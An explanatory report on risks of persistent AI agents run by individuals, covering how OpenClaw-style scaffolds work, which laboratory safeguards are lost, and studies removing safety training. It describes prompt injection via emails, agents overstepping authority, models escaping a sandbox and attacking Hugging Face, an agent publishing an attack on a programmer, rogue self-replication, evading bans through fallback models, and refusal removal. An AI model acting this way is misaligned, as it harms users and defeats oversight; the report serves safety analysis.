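# Alignment risks of persistent AI agents built and run by individuals

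## How a home-built persistent agent works

A persistent AI agent is a language model inside software that lets it use tools, keep memories between sessions and start work without being asked. Companies sell these agents, but since late 2025 individuals have also been running their own on a home computer or a cheap rented server, mostly using free software that they customize. The best-known package is OpenClaw. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers publish their code. People message their OpenClaw agent over WhatsApp or Telegram and give it access to their email, calendar and files.

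AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it want, within limits that others could accept. The laboratories that train models work on this both before and after release by training the models to refuse some requests, testing how they behave and monitoring how customers use them. A home-built agent combines one of these models with instructions, memories and permissions, and no laboratory has tested that combination. Some operators also replace the model with one that someone has modified to remove its refusals. How much of the laboratory's work still applies depends on how the agent is built.

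### What the agent consists of

The central component of the agent is a language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The model retains nothing between requests, and each request starts from the same trained parameters. If an agent seems to remember Tuesday's conversation on Thursday, it is because another program saved Tuesday's text and included it in the model's input.

That other program is the scaffold, also called a harness. It assembles the model's input, sends it to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request in an agreed format, such as to run a command or send an email, the scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. The actions the scaffold can carry out are called the agent's tools. One of them is usually a shell, which runs any command a person could type at the machine, so an agent with only a few tools can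 still do a great many things.

The operator is the person who sets the agent up, holds its accounts and can shut it down. The provider is the organisation that trained the model or serves it over the internet. *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 trial of six OpenClaw agents by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, calls the operator the "owner" and everyone else who talks to the agent a "non-owner".

What makes one OpenClaw agent different from the next is mostly a folder of plain text files, the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, part of the project's documentation as of late November 2026, gives its contents:

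- AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions, including rules, priorities and how to use memory.
- SOUL.md is the persona file, with the agent's character, tone and boundaries.
- IDENTITY.md records its name and emoji.
- USER.md describes the operator: preferences, relationships, current projects.
- MEMORY.md is the long-term memory file, and a separate dated log for each day holds the detail.
- A skills folder contains add-ons, each a set of instructions and sometimes program code that gives the agent a new ability.

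A new operator fills in the first few of these through a one-time opening conversation, naming the agent and choosing its personality.

None of this alters the model. SOUL.md affects the model's behaviour only because the scaffold pastes it into the prompt at the start of every session and training has made models inclined to follow instructions they find there. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from the research group behind the February trial, describes the file as covering values as well as personality. A home operator therefore writes in a text editor some of what a laboratory would try to instil by training. By default, OpenClaw passes on at most 20,000 characters from any one file and 60,000 from all the files together, and cuts the rest, including any rules in it.

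### One heartbeat, step by step

A persistent agent runs on a schedule, which distinguishes it from a chatbot that keeps good notes. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes the project's original scheduling mechanism, the heartbeat, as it stood in July 2026. For example, an operator's checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, might contain one line asking the agent to scan the inbox for anything urgent.

Every 30 minutes (every hour with some Anthropic log-ins), a timer goes off in the gateway, the OpenClaw process that runs permanently on the operator's machine. The gateway postpones the run if the agent is busy and skips it outside any active hours the operator has set. No active hours are set by default, so heartbeats continue through the night. The gateway also skips the run if HEARTBEAT.md exists but is blank, which saves the price of a model call. If the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model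 works out what to do.

Next the gateway assembles the text for the model. Unless the operator has chosen a lighter setting, this text contains the workspace files, the history of the main conversation and then a standard message where a user's message would go. The files include MEMORY.md because heartbeats run in the main private session, where OpenClaw loads it. The standard message tells the model to read HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly and reply HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention. It also includes the instruction "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats".

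The model then decides what to do by generating whatever text its training makes likely after all that input. In the example, it would probably generate a call to the email tool. The gateway runs the call and returns a list of messages, and the model continues from there. If a landlord has written about a leak, the model might write an alert for the operator. If all the messages are advertising, it might reply HEARTBEAT_OK, which the gateway discards.

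What the agent may do depends on the operator's settings. Its tools start in the workspace folder, but OpenClaw warns that they can reach the rest of the machine unless the operator turns on sandboxing, which confines programs to a walled-off area. Shapira and colleagues point out that on a personal computer, the default puts all local files, credentials and services within reach. Operators can make some commands wait for their approval. The approval card also offers "Always allow", which lets later runs of the same scheduled job proceed without a prompt, according to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*.

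The agent can then add a line to the day's log, move a fact into MEMORY.md, or revise HEARTBEAT.md if the operator has asked it to keep the checklist current. In the February trial, the agents could modify every file in the workspace, including their own operating instructions. Just before OpenClaw compresses a conversation that has grown too long for the model's input, it also prompts the agent to save anything important.

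Each heartbeat starts from the files as the previous one left them. The agent can therefore keep reading a mistaken note, or a sentence that a stranger planted in an email, long after it was saved. Many small edits can also add up to drift, a gradual change in an agent's behaviour that nobody decided on.

The operator may see little of this activity. By default, the July version did not deliver heartbeat messages anywhere, and its chat window hid both the standard prompt and the HEARTBEAT_OK replies, though the stored transcript could still contain them.

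OpenClaw's developers replaced the heartbeat in autumn 2026. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, a new installation gets an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check". Like the heartbeat, it runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation, but it waits until the agent is idle and reports to the operator by direct message. The software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. Instead, each job has scratch notes, which the model sees on every run and can rewrite. The agent therefore still runs in a loop and can still edit part of its own next prompt. Studies from the first half of 2026 describe the heartbeat, not its replacement.

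### Scheduled jobs

OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* lists five triggers that can start a job: a set time, a fixed interval, a calendar rule such as every weekday at seven, the end of another program, and new output from a program that runs continuously. For some recurring jobs, the agent can propose the time of its next check, within limits set in advance. Jobs that run in a fresh session come with OpenClaw's "unattended run contract". Under it, the model must assume that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything, and its final reply must be the finished work, not a plan or a question.

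Agents can also create jobs. OpenClaw limits such a job to the tools the agent had when it created it, and the agent cannot expand that list later. A job that the operator creates gets every tool unless the operator restricts the list.

Anyone who wants to stop an agent has to know about these jobs. Deleting a conversation doesn't stop the jobs that began in it, and OpenClaw displays a warning about this when the user deletes one. A job that watches another program's output restarts after interruptions and gateway restarts until someone disables or deletes it.

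The model can also vary from job to job. OpenClaw recommends lighter, cheaper models for routine work and lets the operator name fallbacks in case the first choice fails. The example in its documentation lists an OpenAI model, then a free copy of Meta's Llama. So the model that runs a job overnight may be weaker than the one the operator chats with, and may come from another company with different safety training.

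In early 2026, agents made less use of all this than the design permits. Shapira and colleagues were surprised to find that their agents rarely scheduled anything unless the owner told them to, and kept asking for detailed instructions even after being told to act on their own. An instruction to check email and respond when appropriate took days of revision because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered. Scheduled jobs often failed to run until an OpenClaw upgrade on 10 February. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Both models have stronger successors, so today's agents may be less passive.

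### The frameworks people use

The idea is older than OpenClaw. AutoGPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed a goal, and the program had the model write a plan, choose a command, look at the result and repeat the process. The program asked permission at each step unless the user had turned on a "continuous" mode. AutoGPT drew enormous attention, but it often got stuck repeating itself. It was also barely persistent, since the work started with a typed goal and stopped when the user closed the program.

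Letta grew out of MemGPT, a 2023 research project at the University of California, Berkeley, that had a model manage its own memory. ElizaOS came out of the cryptocurrency scene in 2024 and runs characters that post on social media. Local companion set-ups, such as the widely used SillyTavern, are for people who want a conversation partner or a role-play character, often one that no company can alter and whose chats no company can read.

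OpenClaw followed in November 2025, the month of its first commit (its first saved piece of code), according to Willison (2026) in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*. Willison also set out to count the names the project has had since. OpenClaw's main rival, Hermes Agent, comes from Nous Research, which trains its own open-weight models.

| Framework | What persists | What runs unprompted | Models it accepts |
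|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT (as of 2023) | Files and notes saved during a run | The loop, once a user has set a goal | OpenAI's |
| Letta | Memory blocks that the agent edits, and message history, in a database | Optional background agents that reorganise memory | Hosted and local |
| ElizaOS | A character file and a database of memories | Timed posts and replies on social media | Hosted and local |
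| OpenClaw | Workspace files, transcripts, scheduled jobs | The half-hourly check, scheduled jobs, watchers | Hosted and local |
| Hermes Agent | Persona, user and memory files, skills, scheduled jobs | Scheduled jobs | Hosted and local |
| SillyTavern and similar | A character card, chat logs, background notes | Usually nothing; add-ons can make the character write first | Hosted and local |

According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, SOUL.md defines Hermes Agent's identity, and the agent maintains USER.md and MEMORY.md. The scaffold takes a snapshot of the two memory files when a session starts, so a note saved during a session takes effect only in the next one. Scheduled jobs start in fresh sessions with no memory of the current chat, and Nous Research's *Automate Anything with Cron* tells operators to put everything the agent needs into the job's prompt. Nous Research also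 explains that a job follows the agent's main model unless the operator has pinned it to a particular one. A single command could therefore switch many unattended jobs from a commercial model to an uncensored one.

GitHub stars give a rough idea of interest, though they are closer to bookmarks than to installations. ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) put OpenClaw at about 389,000 stars in September and Hermes Agent at about 243,000, up from 6,000 six months earlier. These figures are uncertain because the item is a machine-written summary of a blog post. Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* that interest in OpenClaw had by then cooled substantially from a peak in March.

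Version 2.0, released at the end of August, shifted the project towards use by teams, with shared sessions, role-based permissions, stronger sandboxing and better audit records. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also lists changes to installation, memory, skills and automations. The project has kept changing since then, and Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026) had collected 457 notes by 11 November, the latest from that day. Security improvements help only the operators who install them, so an agent set up in February and never updated still has February's defaults.

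### Open weights, home hardware and safety training

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training produced, and whoever has them can run the model. A hosted model's weights stay on the provider's computers. The user sends text and gets text back, and the provider can log the exchange, filter it or close the account. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and change it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

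Whether a model fits on a home computer depends mainly on memory. A model with N parameters, stored at b bits each, takes up about N × b / 8 bytes. At 4 bits, a common compromise that loses some quality, a model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on a 24-gigabyte gaming graphics card. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits it would need 1,400 gigabytes, or nearly sixty such cards. Running a model that does fit now takes little technical skill. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make a downloaded model available to other software on the same machine, and OpenClaw's *Release notes* for version 2026.9.2 describe a guided set-up that picks a configuration to suit the operator's computer and checks that the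 model can use tools.

After its main training run, a model will continue almost any text, including a bomb-making manual. Developers then give it safety training, using example conversations and ratings of its answers, until it refuses harmful requests and responds acceptably to most others. Safety training changes the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so anyone who downloads the weights gets its effects too, and can remove them by training the model further or editing the weights. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has deliberately altered to stop it refusing requests, and hobbyists have published thousands of them.

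### How far open models trail closed ones

The capability gap between open-weight and closed models determines how competent an agent can be when no provider is involved. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched or exceeded an open-weight model's score on an index of benchmark results. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

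The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Earlier flagship releases were mostly two to six months behind at launch. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores sooner with unreleased models.

Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. A plausible reason is that developers of open models tune more heavily to the public tests, which would make the private figure a better guide to the gap on unfamiliar work.

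An agent that runs entirely on home hardware probably lags the frontier by more than ten months, because all these comparisons use the best open-weight models, which need a rack of server hardware. An operator with one graphics card uses a far smaller model. Most operators who want Kimi K3.1 Pro will rent it from a company that runs it, so a third party can again log their use and cut it off.

### Four set-ups

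The evidence about these agents comes from quite different arrangements, and a finding about one does not automatically hold for another.

1. **A laboratory's own agent.** The same company trains the model, writes the scaffold and can test the two together. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples.
2. **A private scaffold on a hosted model.** The operator chooses the persona, memory, tools and schedule, while the model stays on a provider's computers. The two agents in the February trial that used Claude Opus belong here.
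3. **A private scaffold on unmodified open weights.** The operator runs the model as its developer released it. The safety training is intact, but no provider sees what the agent does.
4. **A private scaffold on modified open weights.** The operator, or a stranger who published the file, has changed the model. The purpose may be to remove refusals, or it may be something innocent such as a better writing style.

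Real installations can mix these set-ups. A rented open-weight model has the same training as in the third set-up, but its host can intervene, as in the second. An agent with fallback models can move between set-ups within a single night while keeping the same name, persona and memories.

### Misalignment, misuse and attack

The same harmful act can have different causes. Suppose an agent sends a private document to someone who should not have it. If the operator wanted the document kept private and the agent sent it while finishing another task, that is misalignment, because the agent pursued something its operator did not ask for or would not accept. If the operator told the agent to leak the document, that is misuse. If an outsider hid an instruction in a web page or an email and the agent obeyed it, that is a prompt injection attack, which works because the model receives the operator's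 words and the outsider's words as one stretch of text.

Removing a model's refusals makes misuse easier almost by definition. Only experiments can show whether it also makes an agent more likely to act against its own operator. For attacks, the scaffold matters at least as much as the model, particularly who can supply text the agent reads and what its tools can access.

The three can be hard to tell apart from outside. An operator may write a combative persona file, forget about it, and be dismayed weeks later when the agent acts in keeping with it. The agent MJ Rathbun raised this difficulty in February 2026, when it published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. Resolving such a case requires the persona file, the memory files and the logs, and the operator of a home-built agent is usually the only person who has them.

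## Which safeguards are lost outside a laboratory: the argument from design

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, a line of always-on agents that each have their own cloud computer and browser. A dot handles recurring work, follows up by text message, email or Slack, and generally does what people set up OpenClaw to do. Unlike with OpenClaw, one company trained the model, wrote the scaffold and runs both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model inside dots, has an appendix on the agent as a whole. We can use it to go through the protections around a laboratory's persistent agent and ask who would supply each one when an individual runs the agent.

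### The protections around a laboratory's agent

The first safeguard is safety training. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse certain requests and to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. On a fixed set of cyberattack jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is slightly unfair because OpenAI aimed the attacks at older models. OpenAI ran these tests without its production filters, so the refusals came from the weights, and any scaffold that calls those weights benefits from the training.

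OpenAI then tested the model and the scaffold together. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, a third of which were attempts to make it leak information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the attacks worked. Another test gave dots a chain of related jobs in one persistent workspace, and the limits of their authority often changed along the way. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five jobs between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. No run contained a severe breach. A test of single tasks would probably have missed this pattern. Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked for permission, so OpenAI changed the rules and tested again.

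While the agent runs, OpenAI filters its inputs and outputs. A fast classifier looks for biological and cybersecurity content, and a second model reviews whatever the classifier flags and can block the reply. Another model, Auto-review, checks certain commands before they run. Separately from these filters, a usage monitor reads the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. The monitor can pause the agent if it seems to be exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the pause, since the monitor runs alongside the agent.

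The remaining protections exist because OpenAI controls the service. It can suspend accounts, change or withdraw the model, and investigate when something goes wrong. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two of its models with their safety filters off, they escaped a sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, judging by retrospective tests, the production safeguards of the time would have prevented the attack. OpenAI is also accountable for the product. Its leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient for launch, and anyone harmed by a dot knows which company to complain to.

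### What happens to each protection

The entries below are inferred from who runs each part of the system. They cover the safeguards that someone other than the operator still provides. A careful operator can replace some of the missing ones.

| Safeguard | Laboratory's own agent | Private scaffold, hosted model | Private scaffold, unmodified open weights | Private scaffold, modified open weights |
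|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Kept | Kept | Kept | Weakened or gone |
| Testing of the finished system | Kept | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Kept | Weakened | Gone | Gone |
| Usage monitoring | Kept | Weakened | Gone | Gone |
| Account suspension | Kept | Weakened | Gone | Gone |
| Updates and recall | Kept | Weakened | Gone | Gone |
| Incident investigation | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
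| Named responsible party | Kept | Weakened | Weakened | Gone |

When an operator connects OpenClaw to a hosted model, the model keeps its safety training, but the developer's system tests don't cover the operator's setup. OpenAI tested Astra in its own scaffolds, and nobody has tested it with a particular operator's SOUL.md, six months of memory files and a skill downloaded last week.

An agent run on a private scaffold keeps only some of the filters. The provider's classifiers still screen its traffic, but it loses Auto-review, which is part of OpenAI's scaffold. It also loses the system prompt of the company's own product, the text that the model receives before anything the user writes, because a private scaffold sends its own prompt instead. Laboratories use system prompts to patch weaknesses in their models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported problems with child safety in its newest models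 that it had largely dealt with by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and that it was still working to address in training. In September Anthropic found that the safety instructions in that prompt improved a later model's handling of harmful requests.

Monitoring also has gaps. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes misalignment monitoring on "all tool-using inference" with Astra outside the company, but the full system card lists exceptions for the API, through which other people's software reaches the model. OpenAI does not monitor its Chat Completions interface because, it says, Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. On its Responses interface, a scaffold can send requests without a lasting identifier. OpenAI still checks each of these requests, but it cannot link them into a history or pause the agent automatically.

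Account suspension is a weaker safeguard because the operator keeps the agent's persona and memories on disk and can open an account with another provider. The provider can update the model but not the scaffold, and after an incident it has at most a log of requests. It may know who pays for the account, but the agent's victim may see only a username.

When someone runs unmodified open weights at home, every safeguard that depended on a provider is lost, and the model's safety training is only as good as its developer made it. The operator decides whether to install updates. Investigators depend on what the operator recorded and is willing to share, but anyone can rerun exactly the same model, whereas a provider may have retired a hosted one. The model still has a known developer, but outsiders may not know who runs the agent.

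Modifying a model removes more safeguards. Even a model altered for an innocent reason may have lost some refusals by accident, and the developer's test results no longer apply to any altered version. The person who altered the model may have published it under a pseudonym, in which case neither that person nor the agent's operator is named. Investigators can still rerun the model if they can identify which of thousands of variants the agent was using.

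### Several providers, each with part of the record

An agent may use several models, although the table treats each agent as if it used one. It might read mail with a cheap hosted model, write code with Claude and run its night-time jobs on a local copy of Llama. Each provider can examine only the requests it receives. OpenAI's threat model includes people who combine "individually permissible steps" across sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes a 30-day data retention rule that Anthropic adopted partly to catch abuse spread over many requests. Longer retention helps detect such abuse only among requests sent to the same company.

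How much of an agent's activity each provider misses depends on the scaffold. If one conversation moves from model to model, the scaffold usually resends the history, so the second provider can read what the first model did. Scheduled jobs that start in fresh sessions are harder to monitor, because the provider receives no history and only the operator's machine holds the full record. Bans may also fail to stop an agent, because a scaffold with a list of fallback models can handle a closed account like any other failure and call the next model. These gaps can arise without bad intent, since people mix models to save money.

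### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A hosted model can be recalled. Access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Any private agent that relied on them had to switch models or stop.

A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer cannot shut it down. Deleting the model from a download site does not affect copies people already have. A developer who discovers a dangerous flaw can publish a better version and ask people to switch, but operators who prefer the old one, perhaps because of the flaw, can keep using it indefinitely.

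### Why the losses might matter

The security expert Bruce Schneier gives one reason to think that the lost safeguards were preventing something. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, a Foreign Policy essay he reposted in August 2026, he writes that the harness determines what a model does and how, and that it contains the controls and guardrails. He adds that a harness can also make a model more capable, citing the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model in a more sophisticated harness to reproduce the results of Anthropic's Mythos in finding software vulnerabilities. A laboratory that tests a model in a plain harness can therefore underestimate what the model will do in a better one. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) had similarly argued that tests before release cannot account for the tools, fine-tuning and structure that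 users add afterwards.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this view. If OpenAI's retrospective tests are right, the difference came from the system around the models. But the attack began inside a laboratory, which suggests that being a laboratory is not a safeguard in itself.

Much of OpenClaw lies outside the model, in components the model's developer does not maintain. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies five of these where trust can fail: the gateway, the runtime that assembles the model's input, the tools, the skills and the stored sessions.

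*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) extends the argument. It divides an agent into seven layers, from the model through memory and tools up to governance, and offers a theorem that a control at one layer has zero power to detect an attack localised at another. How far this applies in practice depends on whether attacks stay in one layer. A poisoned memory file does eventually reach the model, and a well-trained model may recognise a bad instruction when it gets there. The survey's review of the literature is stronger evidence. It covers 116 papers published up to April 2026 and finds no benchmark for threats that accumulate across sessions, the kind to which a persistent agent is most exposed. OpenAI's chained-task test has since filled some of this gap for its own agent, and the results got worse as the chain grew.

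Another of OpenAI's results, however, suggests that changing the scaffold can make little difference. On workplace tasks that OpenAI chose because they were likely to cause trouble, Astra's rate of severe misalignment was 0.84% in the dots scaffold and about the same in Codex. This is weak evidence about home-built scaffolds, because both of these are professional ones with rules about when to ask permission. How much difference a change of scaffold usually makes would have to be measured.

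Monitoring fails on a private machine because nobody is there to do it. Chan and colleagues use "visibility" for information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess three ways to get it: identifiers attached to an agent's actions, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. All three are easiest for a deployer, a company that runs the agent for its users and so sees every input and output. Individuals who run agents on their own hardware, or who build one agent from several companies' models, bypass the deployer.

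Chan and colleagues therefore consider who else could observe these agents. Cloud companies could notice a very large deployment, but not an agent running on a single graphics card at home. Banks and websites could turn away agents that lack a trusted identifier, though an agent can avoid the official interface and click through the site as a person would. In 2024 there was some reassurance in the fact that the most capable models were available only through deployers, but open models are now only months behind.

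Outsiders also don't know exactly what to look for. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that operate outside human control, points out that existing threat-intelligence methods assume an adversary with human motives who works at human speed. Even where records exist, they can mislead, because an agent's written reasoning might not reflect what it is doing (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025).

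Poor visibility also slows learning from incidents. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds reported agent incidents offline, each alongside a control that lacks only the suspected cause. It reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 replications. Most of the incidents with real-world harm involved no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm with all five models tested. OpenAI could add such a warning to every dot in one update. With home-built agents, someone first has to report the incident, and then each operator has to hear about the fix.

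The worst case in this literature is an agent that no longer needs its operator. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, described this threat model in 2024 and called it rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, lists what such an agent would have to do: make money, acquire computing resources, install and maintain copies of itself on them, and adapt when circumstances or security measures change. Switching off one machine would do little to stop an agent that could do all of this.

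A home-built persistent agent already has some of what it would need to replicate itself, such as an always-on computer, online accounts and a schedule. It is also easy to copy. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, observes that an OpenClaw agent could spread by copying its few text files, without stealing a model's weights. The post compares the potential harm to that of computer viruses and does not consider such agents a likely existential threat. If the copies call a hosted model, the provider can cut them off. Copies that run on open weights don't depend on a provider but need far more hardware. In the tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), publicly available models replicated themselves, though an agent acting on its own initiative would face additional barriers.

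The agent would also have to keep itself running against its operator's wishes, and nothing in OpenClaw's design gives a reason to expect that. Agents probably end up unsupervised more often through neglect, when an operator loses interest and the scheduled jobs keep running until the credit card expires.

### Why they might matter less

The standard reply comes from the debate over open models, where Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and others argued in 2024 that what matters is marginal risk, the harm that open models make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. To measure it, an analyst should name a specific threat, find out how common it already is and how well current defences handle it, and then ask what the open model adds. On this view, an uncensored model's ability to write a scam email is weak evidence of added risk,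 because scammers could already write them and spam filters work the same way whoever wrote the message.

For agents, the right comparison depends on the harm. A person who wants to misuse an agent could instead write an ordinary script, or lie to a hosted agent about the purpose of the task. For misalignment, the alternative is a laboratory's agent, which also goes wrong, as when dots overstepped in about a fifth of the longest chains. The added risk of building an agent at home is the difference between the two agents' failure rates, and a table that marks safeguards as "gone" gives neither rate. This marginal comparison can miss cumulative risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next and small increases can add up without anyone objecting to the total.

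The safeguards also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face could not get hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic to help analyse the attack, because both laboratories restrict cybersecurity work. Foreign Policy recounts that it used GLM-5.2 instead, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Defenders also write proof-of-concept exploits to check whether a flaw is real. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% under the settings for approved defenders. OpenAI vets people for this approval, and individuals can apply. Open models are released with safety training, but Schneier is right that nothing makes an operator keep it. He thinks attempts at control are futile, partly because an open model such as Kimi K3 cannot have guardrails, though that claim is too strong for models as released.

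Others object to the monitoring itself. Chan and colleagues set out this objection at length, although they want more visibility. If agents handle more and more of a person's affairs, information about the agent becomes information about the person, and a government could easily seek it from a company that runs everyone's agents. Because a few companies dominate cloud computing, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. And if useful services admitted only certified agents, people would have to accept whatever logging the certified companies imposed. An agent that runs on its user's own machine is a defence against all this. Recent events give the worry some support. Forrester comments that Anthropic's retention rule makes safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts", and the June suspension deprived people, through no fault of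 their own, of a model they relied on.

This argument is much stronger against compulsory monitoring and bans than against the other measures in the table. Testing an agent doesn't threaten anyone's privacy, and operators can keep logs at home and hand them over only after an incident. Chan and colleagues suggest free identifiers that people could attach to their own agents, similar to the free security certificates that the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues to websites. Operators who used these identifiers might face less legal liability.

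A private agent on one graphics card runs a weaker model than the laboratories do, and the damage it can do is mostly limited to what its operator has connected to it. These limits are less reassuring for many agents together, because agents built from the same components share vulnerabilities, as Chan and colleagues note. One bad default in OpenClaw, or one popular malicious skill, could affect a great many homes at once.

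### Evidence that would decide between them

Most of this disagreement is about measurable quantities. The cleanest experiment would keep the task and the model fixed while changing the scaffold from a laboratory's to a typical home one, and then keep the scaffold fixed while replacing the model with an uncensored version. If the agent did hardly any more unrequested harm after either change, the losses in the table would be real but would matter little. The matched controls in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* could be used to test whether a missing safeguard caused incidents that have already happened.

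Providers already have some of the relevant data. OpenAI's monitor covers part of the traffic from private scaffolds, so the company could publish how often the monitor pauses those agents, how often the pauses are justified, and how both figures compare with those for dots. If justified pauses were very rare, an operator without the monitor would lose little, but frequent ones would be hard for the marginal-risk side to explain.

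Data on how many people use each set-up, and whether their agents tend to fail together, would help in assessing the risk from scale. Researchers studying rogue replication could look for agents that keep paying for their own computing after their operators have tried to stop them, and measure how long companies take to remove them. The argument about user control is partly about values, since no measurement can determine how much surveillance a given amount of safety is worth. But it would be much easier to resolve in practice if operators turned out to keep good logs and share them when their agents hurt someone.

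## Experiments on fine-tuning and the removal of safety training

An open-weight model's safety training is stored in its weights, so researchers can, without the developer's help, change the weights and test how well the training lasts. They have found that someone can remove a model's refusals on purpose, and that training on harmless data can weaken them by accident. They have also found that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in areas the examples didn't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

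### Why safety training can be undone

Safety training is very small compared with the main training run, in which a model picks up most of its knowledge. It changes how the model responds to a request for help with a nerve agent, but it doesn't remove the model's knowledge of the chemistry. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes an earlier paper that describes fine-tuning as adding a "wrapper" on top of capabilities that remain underneath.

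Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Since safety training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, more fine-tuning can reverse it. People can also edit the weights directly to suppress the internal activity that refusals depend on. A small change is enough because neither method has to teach the model new knowledge, such as chemistry. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, developers can only hope to make this burdensome.

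Fine-tuning can also remove safety training from some hosted models, because some providers let customers fine-tune them. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) lists earlier studies that did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. But a provider can inspect the training examples and withdraw the altered model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models.

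### Deliberate removal

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test so far. The researchers altered 21 open-weight models in nine ways and scored the altered models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether each answer complied, how specific it was and how convincing it was. They counted only versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, to exclude models that the process had badly damaged.

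All 21 models had at least one altered version that scored above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a size that runs easily at home, scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no better at keeping their refusals. After the same treatment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 90% rule and searched only for the most harmful-looking result, one version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test. Such a model might agree to any request but be of little use. The results with the rule in place show that refusals can be removed without such damage.

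These figures are worst cases, because the researchers tried dozens of variations of each attack and reported the most harmful one. A hobbyist's own attack might be less effective, but they can also download one of the thousands of models that others have already altered, which requires no skill.

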